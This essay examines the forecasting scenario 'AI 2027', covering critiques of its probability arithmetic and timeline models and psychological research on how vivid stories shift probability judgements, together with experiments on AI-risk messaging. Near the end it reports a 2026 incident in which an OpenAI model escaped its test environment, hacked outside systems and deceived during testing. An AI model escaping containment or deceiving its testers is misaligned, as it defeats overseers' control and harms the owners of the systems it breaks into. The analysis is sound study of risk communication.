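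This is a fair description of how the story reads, and the scene changes probably do make it easier to accept. But Marcus also complains that the story gives no actual means of building each new agent. No forecaster could fully meet that demand, because anyone who could describe the discoveries of 2027 in detail would already have made them. The story does offer a general cause, which is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Whether that is enough depends on how strong the effect is and when it begins, and the story cannot establish either.

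Marcus calls the scenario "a house of improbable longshots". He supposes that it needs eight of them, gives each a 5 per cent chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent for simplicity. The probability that all eight happen is then 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. He concludes that the chance of humanity ending up as the story describes within a decade is indistinguishable from zero.

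Most of that result comes from the assumption of independence. Suppose the first step has a 5 per cent chance, as Marcus says, but each of the other seven has a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.6⁷, or about 1 in 700, which is roughly 36 million times higher. Both percentages are invented, but Marcus's calculation assumes that an AI that has already automated programming and then AI research is no more likely than before to achieve the next advance. He also treats a late step as a failed one. As he says, a late step would delay everything that depends on it, but the same events could still happen in 2031.

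Marcus is right that the story is very improbable, even at 1 in 700. But the same calculation would give a very low probability to any story with as much detail, including one in which AI progress stalls, investors lose patience and a named company goes bankrupt in a given month. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, observed that however the world turns out, many unlikely specific things will have happened. Somebody deciding how much to worry needs the total probability of all the stories that end badly. A hundred mutually exclusive stories of this kind, each with a probability of 0.2 per cent, would add up to 20 per cent. Marcus's calculation is little help in estimating that total, and neither is *AI 2027*, which describes only one such story.

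### The models behind the date

Marcus is kinder about the appendix that defends the date, and finds its argument decent. But he says it shows only that superhuman programming could arrive in 2027, and that the story depends on much else as well. The estimates support him. In the more complex of the appendix's two models, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Lifland's median was 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2025 to beyond 2050. His co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic had a median of 2027 and an interval ending in 2044. A third estimate, from a group called FutureSearch, had a median of 2032. Lifland's overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the model, was 2030.

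The appendix, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of its models. Titotal had been content to wait for the predictions to fail, but decided to respond when the scenario kept spreading.

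The simpler model extends a trend in AI time horizons reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Each then guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose ten years.

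The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, growth is exponential. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, the horizon then reaches Jurkovic's threshold after about 45 months and Lifland's after about 73. The forecasters gave a similar weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. That curve reaches the two thresholds after about 29 and 37 months. It also reaches infinity soon afterwards, because the doubling times form a shrinking series:

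4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Titotal pointed out that the starting horizon does not affect this limit. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work would reach an infinite horizon in the same 45 months. The forecasters gave no uncertainty for the 10 per cent, one of the most influential numbers in the model, or for the starting horizon, although METR's graph showed error bars.

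Past data could not determine the shape of the curve. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements of AI time horizons, and both fitted almost equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal argued that with only 11 data points, a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing a suitable curve, and drew six curves whose dates ranged from less than a year away to never.

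Both models also assume that AI already speeds up AI research and will do so increasingly, so even the "exponential" version grows faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the speed-up equation backwards, it implied that research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by 3 to 30 per cent. The more elaborate model appeared to begin by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but its code actually used dates that the forecasters had supplied. The group had also circulated a striking graph of the superexponential trend that neither model had produced.

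The second model then adds the time AI would need to close a list of gaps between passing a test and doing a programmer's whole job. An exchange in *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at listing such gaps and tend to discover new ones once AI has closed the old ones. If so, the model has left out steps, and each missing step makes its predicted date too early.

### What the authors conceded

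The authors agreed that the graph did not represent their model, withdrew one argument for the superexponential curve, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland had by then released a revision that put a range around the 10 per cent. But *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the remaining faults make the model "bad".

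Their main disagreement with titotal is about what to do when data are missing. Titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical support or fit past observations well before anyone bases decisions on it. The authors would rather estimate every factor they think important, by judgement if necessary, because the simpler alternatives leave some of those factors out. Titotal's critique offered no alternative model and recommended plans that would work under many different futures. In their reply, the authors challenged others to build a better model. *The practical value of flawed models*, by a reader who accepted titotal's technical points, defends using imperfect models.

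Lifland also defended the superexponential curve in an AXRP interview. He argued that an AI better than the best humans at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. He added that an AI able to do a hundred-year task needs few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one, while going from one minute to five requires many. If this is right, the curve has to bend upwards at some point, but that could happen in 2027 or in 2053. When Filan asked how to tell, Lifland said this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set the numbers largely by asking himself how much harder one length of task was than another.

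The AI 2027 team seem right that an explicit guess is better than a hidden one. Titotal could find the faults in their model only because they had published the code and a written description of the method, though the description contained almost no equations. But a model with so many guessed inputs mostly shows what those guesses imply, and readers could easily have mistaken its simulations and graphs for measurements. Titotal's critique therefore undermines the impression of rigour more than the claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The team replied that they would still give this more than a 10 per cent chance without any superexponential growth, and 10 per cent is plenty to justify preparing for it.

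### The model of December 2025

At the end of 2025 the group replaced both models with a single one, and the change in the forecast shows how loosely the old models had constrained the date. With every input at Lifland's median, the time-horizon model had forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model forecasts it for December 2031.

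The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years between the first and last of these dates to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it becomes superhuman. The old model contained an unnoticed assumption that software improvements never get harder to find, and a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. The group attributes about one more year to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, another to recognising that research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people to think of them, and the last to revised estimates, mainly of how horizons grow. It says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

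The group could have found much of this delay in April 2025 by examining its own assumptions more closely. This supports titotal's general warning, although the new model still relies on METR's trend and still favours a superexponential curve. The group has since added other methods, described in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that depend less on that curve.

The new forecasts also span a wide range of dates, which a story with a single timeline cannot convey. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, was mid-2032. He gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2085.

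Kokotajlo, by contrast, told readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement that he still expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later. His confidence in that sequence had never depended on the timeline models. Those models estimate only when AI will become good enough at programming, so improving them could not confirm the sequence.

### Getting the main features right

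Kokotajlo's remark suggests the usual defence of an improbable story, that it only has to resemble the future in its main features. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely option on the most important points, such as timing, whether AI has the wrong goals, and how involved the government gets. The team expected less accuracy from the smaller details.

The arithmetic supports this defence up to a point. Suppose the main features of *AI 2027* are that AI takes over AI research, progress then speeds up sharply, the resulting systems have goals their makers did not intend, and competition keeps anyone from stopping in time. If each has a 70 per cent chance given those before it, together they have a 24 per cent chance. The story might also specify that China steals a model in a particular month, that the decision falls to a committee, and that the AI kills people with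 a biological weapon. If each of these details has a 20 per cent chance, the total falls to about 0.2 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a writer can reasonably take the broad claim seriously while expecting the full story to be wrong. The broad claim is also a conjunction, so a reader who gives each of its four features a 50 per cent chance should put it at about 6 per cent.

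The defence works only if the authors name the main features before events unfold. Otherwise they can call whatever comes true a main feature and whatever does not a detail. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not name them in advance, although their notes flag some individual guesses. The closest thing to a list at publication was Alexander's one-paragraph summary in *Introducing AI 2027*. It includes the Chinese theft and a government that starts to take AI seriously in early 2027, both of which a defender might now prefer to call details.

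Even with a list, it can be hard to tell which details are minor. One small difference Kokotajlo expected between the story and reality was that no company would have as large a lead as OpenBrain. In *AI 2027* the other American companies are three to nine months behind, and the slowdown ending depends on that lead because OpenBrain uses it to replace Agent-4 with a safer system. If its rivals were only weeks behind, the committee could still vote to slow down, but a competitor would finish an equally dangerous AI before the safer one was ready. Events up to the vote would be almost the same, but the remedy in the hopeful ending would no longer work.

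## How imagining a story changes judgements of probability

Every event that an author adds to a story makes the whole story less probable, yet readers often judge it more probable. Psychologists have studied this mistake since the 1970s, and people who distrust detailed forecasts often cite their results. The same research found an opposite mistake, in which people underestimate the probability of an event that could happen in many ways until someone lists them. The experiments were about elections, illnesses, tennis matches and wars, not AI scenarios, so applying the results to *AI 2027* takes some guesswork.

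### The conjunction fallacy

In July 1982 forecasters from industry, universities and research institutes met at a congress in Istanbul. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report a test they gave to 115 of them, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations in the same year. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

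A suspension of relations after an invasion is still a suspension of relations, so the second group's estimate should have been no higher than the first group's. It was more than three times as high. The underlying inconsistency is probably larger, because the two powers could also have suspended relations for other reasons. If an invasion of Poland accounted for half the chance of a suspension, the second group's estimate of 0.47 per cent would imply a 0.94 per cent chance of a suspension for any reason, nearly seven times the first group's estimate.

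Two other questions produced the same pattern. The forecasters put the chance of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller here because people who imagine such a fall think of a price rise unprompted. In a separate study of 245 Canadian students, one group put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent. Another group put the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

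In each case the added event supplies a cause, and adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked students to rank the possible findings of a police investigation by probability. In one group, 23 per cent ranked the statement that he had killed an employee above the statement that he was a drug addict. In another group, the first statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50 per cent ranked it above drug addiction. The longer statement covers fewer cases, since he might have killed for revenge or in self-defence, but it gives him a motive.

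Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so one can object that none of them contradicted themselves. A forecaster who read only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland, and might have given a higher estimate if someone had mentioned it. On that reading, the figure of 0.14 per cent was too low, and the longer version partly corrected the mistake. The experiment shows that the two figures are inconsistent, but not which was closer to the truth.

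But people also make the error when they see both statements at once. Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. Most of the students seem to have judged which description suited her better.

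The researchers then tried to make the mistake harder to make. When they changed the first statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent still rated the longer statement as more likely. When they asked students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent chose the longer one. Training helped in a version that asked for ratings. Only 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake in that version.

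Knowing medicine protected people from this error less than knowing statistics did. In another experiment, 103 hospital doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. For a woman with blood clots in her lung, one option was partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, and another was partial paralysis with shortness of breath. Across five such problems, an average of 91 per cent ranked the pair of symptoms above the unusual symptom alone. Misreading "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else" does not explain this, since 60 of the 62 doctors asked said they had not read it that way. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the same errors with 24 other doctors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

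The Wimbledon problem is closer to a scenario, because it concerns a future sequence of events. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results of the next year's final, assuming that Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth title, would play in it. Seventy-two per cent thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. A story in which Borg recovers fits what people believed about him better than a lost set alone does.

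The wording of the question also matters. In a problem about a health survey, 65 per cent of students wrongly gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The error rate dropped to 25 per cent when the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11 per cent among students who also had to estimate how many were over 55. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the later dispute in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people reason about frequencies instead of probabilities. The students' answers partly support him, though some students still made the error.

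Readers of a scenario could use this wording to ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI takes over AI research, and in how many of those China has also stolen a leading model. This makes it obvious that the second number cannot exceed the first. But nobody has a sample of futures to count, so the wording can make a reader's estimates consistent without making them accurate.

### Why a good story seems probable

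Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability. But they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, both because of the conjunction fallacy and because people who think in stories tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways.

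Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 93 per cent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The plan then has a 48 per cent chance of success. Success is a single story in which every step is likely. Failure is slightly more likely overall, but it can happen in ten different ways, none of which has more than a 7 per cent chance. Someone who imagines the plan from beginning to end will probably be too confident in it. The race ending of *AI 2027* resembles a successful plan because each step leads naturally to the next, while the many ways events could depart from it are dull.

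People also have good reasons to prefer detail. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of inflation between 6 and 9 per cent may be more useful than one between 3 and 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They accept that this preference may make the error easier to commit, but not that it fully explains the error, because people also make it when they choose bets or estimate numbers.

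*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay popular among people who worry about AI, uses these findings to criticise futurists and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to his predictions. This is a fair warning to anyone who finds *AI 2027* more believable because it specifies a committee vote of 6–4. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by one route or another.

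### The simulation heuristic

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did, although the exercise gave them no information about the candidates' chances.

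Carroll's second experiment gave a more mixed result. He asked 93 undergraduates to imagine the previous year's champion college football team having either a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference.

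Other researchers extended the result to events in people's own lives. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 study) summarises a 1982 paper by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that this could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when they had the chance. The cable experiment recorded what people did as well as what they said, though people may come to want something more for reasons unrelated to probability.

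These results fit what Kahneman and Tversky called the simulation heuristic. It is closely related to the availability heuristic, by which people judge how common something is from how easily examples come to mind. OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic* connects Carroll's work to that of Ulric Neisser, a psychologist who thought that imagining an object and seeing it involve similar mental processes. Readers have no past AI catastrophes to remember, so they may rely more on what they can imagine.

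If ease of imagining matters, trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues tested this with a disease. Imagining the disease raised people's estimates of their chance of catching it when its symptoms were easy to picture, but lowered them when the symptoms were hard to picture. Most people can picture a headache and few can picture an inflamed liver, but how easily people can picture symptoms doesn't affect how common a disease is.

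This effect may influence which AI risks people take seriously. A reader can picture an AI releasing a biological weapon far more easily than the gradual loss of control in the first part of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. If the effect carries over to AI, scenarios will tend to raise concern about dramatic catastrophes, and clumsy descriptions of gradual ones could even lower concern about them, regardless of which kind is more probable.

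Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people became more confident in a possibility after explaining or imagining it. He proposed that, to imagine how something could happen, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do so, they see the problem from that side, interpret the evidence to fit the assumption and look for information that bears on it, so they neglect other possibilities that deserve attention. On this view, any task that requires people to treat a claim as true will make them more confident in it.

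The disease experiment is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Koehler's view, since its participants also had to suppose that the event would happen, and some of them came to think it less likely. Both accounts may be partly right. People who adopt a hypothesis may become more confident if they can easily imagine how it leads to the outcome, and less confident if they struggle to.

If Koehler is right, a scenario's authors face a greater risk of overconfidence than its readers do. Kokotajlo and his colleagues spent more than a year writing *AI 2027* by taking each finished period as given and asking what would follow, which is the kind of task Koehler describes. Repeatedly imagining an event also tends to strengthen the effect. The authors may still have learned a great deal about how events could fit together, but any growth in their confidence that the events would happen deserves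 suspicion.

### Support theory

So far the evidence mostly counts against stories. But someone who has never thought about how an event could happen may underestimate its probability, and listing the ways it could happen can then improve the estimate. The theory in Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) covers this mistake and some of the earlier ones. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

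In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, written *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is A's share of their combined support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

The important assumption is that listing the particular cases a description covers, or "unpacking" it, usually increases its support. In an invented example, suppose "death from an unnatural cause" has a support of 2 and "death from a natural cause" has a support of 8. The judged probability of an unnatural death is then 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent. If listing accidents, murder, suicide and other unnatural causes raises the support for an unnatural death to 3, its probability becomes 3 ÷ 11, or 27 per cent. If listing heart disease, cancer and other natural causes instead raises the support for a natural death to 10, the probability of an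 unnatural death falls to 2 ÷ 12, or 17 per cent. The events are the same in all three cases.

The theory also predicts when the probabilities people give will add up to more than 100 per cent. With only two possibilities, the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. With three or more, a person judging one of them tends to lump the others together as "something else", which has less support than its parts would have separately. Each possibility therefore gets too high a probability.

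Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested both predictions in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* by giving 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors divided 100 per cent between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they gave 50 per cent to the last. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, though together these cover the same cases as the first group's "none of the above". They gave gastroenteritis 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group.

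A doctor may have forgotten a diagnosis that isn't listed, and in that case a longer list helps. Redelmeier and colleagues found a different problem when they gave 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living more than ten years. Only one of these outcomes could happen, so the estimates should add up to no more than 100 per cent, but they add up to 164 per cent.

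Forgetting does not explain this result, because no doctor can have forgotten that a patient might live for more or less than ten years. The outcome named in the question received more attention than the rest. The estimates could be checked against published death rates, which was impossible in Istanbul, and all four groups had overestimated the frequency of the outcome they judged. When the researchers gave medical students only two possibilities, surviving the stay in hospital or dying during it, the averages were 78 and 21 per cent. These add up to 99, close to the 100 that the theory predicts.

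### Political experts and their scenarios

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored political experts' predictions over many years, found the same problem with scenarios. In exercises described in his *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists considered detailed routes to several different futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to outcomes that could not all happen added up to more than 100 per cent.

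The exercise most affected the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, found it easier to reject a story that their idea ruled out. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, but here their usually helpful open-mindedness made them take too many stories seriously. A forecaster can rescale the probabilities to sum to 100%, but the outcomes with the most persuasive stories will still have too large a share.

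Tetlock's exercises matter for AI because many careful readers of scenarios, and everyone who writes several, are trying to think like foxes. For example, a reader who finds all five of CFG's futures for AI plausible has learned something about the range of possibilities, but may assign them probabilities that cannot all be right.

### When detail lowers a probability

Describing an event in more detail can make it seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which listing the particular cases of an event often had this effect, especially when people would have thought of those cases anyway. Redden and Frederick attribute this to the effort of reading a longer description, which people treat as a sign that the event is improbable. Listing familiar cases adds to that effort without telling people anything new.

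Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found another way detail can lower an estimate. In seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, learning the probabilities of the separate pathways to an outcome, as people might from a health warning that lists causes, led them to judge the outcome itself less likely. When there is more than one pathway, each is less probable than the outcome as a whole, and people apparently lowered their estimates towards these smaller probabilities when they should have added the pathways together.

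A critic of scenarios can encourage the reverse of the mistake that the forecasters in Istanbul seemed to make. Readers who see Marcus's figure of 1 in 26 billion for one route to disaster may mistakenly lower their estimate of the chance of disaster by any route.

According to these studies, a vivid story can raise or lower a reader's probability estimates, depending on whether the details are new to the reader, whether they are easy to follow and whether numbers accompany them. *AI 2027* is long, but a professional writer made it easy to read, and most of its events would be new to a general reader. It is therefore more likely to raise estimates than to lower them, though only an experiment with such a scenario could confirm this.

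### Imagining the alternatives

If a story raises confidence by drawing attention away from other possibilities, imagining one of those possibilities should lower that confidence again. This follows from Koehler's account and also from support theory, which predicts that people will judge a claim less probable when the alternative to it is broken down into specific possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore advise doctors to spell out what else could be wrong with a patient, and not to compare one specific diagnosis with an unspecified "anything else".

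A similar exercise seems to reduce overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite earlier studies in which about 20 per cent of the answers people called absolutely certain were wrong, and people were willing to bet money on these answers. In their own experiments, people's confidence matched their accuracy better when they wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong. Writing down a reason in its favour did not help, probably because people had already thought of one.

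For a scenario about AI, the remedy would be a story of similar length and detail in which events go differently. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does this only for the last part, because AI takes over AI research in 2027 in both endings. To correct for the effect of the early chapters, a reader would have to imagine, for example, that Agent-2 is poor at choosing experiments, its successor costs too much to run, and investors stop paying for larger datacentres. Readers would find that future much harder to imagine from a sentence saying that progress might be slower.

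The alternative also has to be believable. Sherman and colleagues' result suggests that someone who tries and fails to picture the opposite outcome may become more confident in the original one. Adding stories can also push the sum of their probabilities above 100 per cent, as happened to Tetlock's experts, so readers should assign probabilities to all the outcomes together instead of judging each story by itself.

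### When a story corrects a judgement and when it distorts one

The same story can make one reader's estimate more accurate and another's less accurate. Suppose a building project can fail in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 6 per cent chance, so the true probability of failure is 30 per cent. One manager has thought of only two of them and puts the risk at 12 per cent. A story about a third raises her estimate to 18 per cent, which is closer to the truth. Another manager has considered all five and correctly says 30 per cent, but he finds the story so convincing that he doubles his figure for that way of failing, which raises his total to 36 per cent.

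A story is therefore most likely to help readers who had not seriously considered the route it describes. The evidence from the Stanford doctors suggests that even experts can neglect possibilities in their own field until someone names them. People new to AI risk may well be neglecting some too, since "AI causes a catastrophe" is vague to anyone who cannot say how it would happen. Another story about stolen models, hidden goals and racing companies gives little new information to specialists who have already thought about them, and any large change in their estimates probably comes from the storytelling.

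A reader who discovers a new route to a broad outcome has reason to raise the probability of that outcome by roughly the probability of the route, but no reason to think it will arrive by that route in particular, with the same company, month and weapon. Readers who finish *AI 2027* somewhat more worried about AI may have learned something. But if they now expect a disaster in mid-2030 following a theft in February 2027, they have made much the same mistake as the people who expected Borg to lose the first set and win the match.

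Readers can guard against the distortion by listing, before they read the story, the ways they think the outcome could happen, with a probability for each and one for "ways I haven't thought of". If the story's route isn't on the list, it falls under that last entry, and readers can ask whether they gave that entry a high enough probability. If the route is on the list, they should change its probability only for a reason that would still seem good without the story, such as a fact about how companies train AI or guard their models.

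## What experiments show about AI risk stories and their readers

Several groups of researchers have given people texts about the dangers of AI and measured the effects on readers. There appears to be no published randomised test of *AI 2027*, or any comparing a long, dated scenario with a plain probability distribution. The evidence comes from shorter texts that share some feature with a scenario, such as a vivid victim, a date or a catastrophe.

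Most of these researchers measured how worried their readers became. Worry is separate from how likely readers think a harm is, how well they understand how it would happen, and what they do.

### Individual victims and statistics

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation", a term Melanie Green and Timothy Brock popularized in a 2000 paper. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that narratives can make imagined events resemble direct experience and make readers less inclined to argue with the message. A story may be more persuasive than a statistic but less informative, because one person's story cannot show how common a harm is.

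Tabi Ward compared the two forms in an honours thesis, which the post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises. Her team wrote short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. They wrote two versions for each risk, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

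Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose more after the stories about individuals. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016), but it was estimated at only 0.06, which would be small on an ordinary five- or seven-point scale. Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06. Ward's team did not vary vividness separately, so something that goes with it, such as sympathy for the victim, could have caused the extra concern instead.

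The most compelling version described the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, since the others came from news reports. Evidently an event can worry people even if it has not happened, although a nerve agent may simply be more frightening than a deepfake. According to the post, existential risks are hard to present through individual victims because their victims are billions of people who have not yet been harmed. *AI 2027* makes little use of individual victims. Its main characters are companies, committees and AI systems, and almost everyone who dies in the race ending is anonymous.

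### Warnings without a story

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested more conventional warnings. They gave 97 Americans with no background in computer science excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, and asked them questions before and after reading.

The researchers report their results as Bayes factors, which state how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. Readers came to see AI's overall effect on society less favourably, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of 37. On whether AI would replace human workers, the data fitted no change seven times better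 than a change.

The result was inconclusive on whether reading changed participants' opinions about humans losing control of AI. This is surprising, because loss of control is much closer to catastrophic risk than the quality of safety testing is. Participants answered different questions about control before and after reading, always in the same order, so a difference between the questions could have hidden a change of opinion.

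Hou and colleagues included these readers mainly to check that a single session could change opinions at all. In their main experiment, with 718 other people, some read about AI systems that "think" and "make decisions", and others read the same information without words that suggest a mind. The wording made little or no difference on nearly every question. This is some evidence against the suspicion that scenarios frighten people by treating AIs as characters who want things and make plans. But the packets were neutral explanations of language models and recommendation systems, which are very different from a story in which an AI plots against its makers.

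In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI, so they had an interest in finding messages that work and no obvious reason to play down extinction.

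Their three explanations are that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers unconnected to their own experience. They apply the second to *AI 2027*, arguing that the public easily dismisses it because its events feel unrealistic to people with no intuition for exponential growth, but they did not test this. One could also argue the reverse, that a month-by-month story is a good way to explain exponential growth to people who cannot picture it from a graph.

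Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an awkward case for their view, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and, they say, influenced opinion and policy. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from the audience's experience, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. If they are right, a story about an unprecedented catastrophe will be more convincing when it can point to something that has already happened.

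### A real incident in place of executives' warnings

Such an event occurred in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped the company's closed test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the time, the research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal Americans. In a dial test, people turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen.

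The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, the firm replaced this argument with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

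The summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was. The firm had also dropped the script's argument that AI makes people stupider, argued instead that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped.

Still, the explanation that Engagious prefers is sensible. Listeners have to trust an executive who gives a warning, but they can judge an incident for themselves. An incident is also real evidence about what AI systems do, so the concern it raises is easier to justify than concern raised by a story about an invented victim. However, a model that hacks and deceives during a test has shown only some of the behaviour in a story like *AI 2027*, which doesn't establish that the rest would follow. Participants who heard about the incident also still brought up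 fiction, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

### Stories about the reader's own life

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to make distant risks feel close by having people write scenarios about themselves. Their software, the As-If Machine, collects details about a person's circumstances and uses a language model to draft the beginning of an event in that person's life. The person then continues the story and can accept or reject suggestions. The scenarios covered cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, which are not AI risks but which most people have never had reason to imagine.

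In the first experiment, with 1,007 participants, one group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist caused by cuts to training grants. A second group read an existing story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The third used the same software as the first to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had the same design and 894 participants. The writers imagined a satellite attack disrupting their day, and the readers read a scenario from a NATO workshop about the consequences of one.

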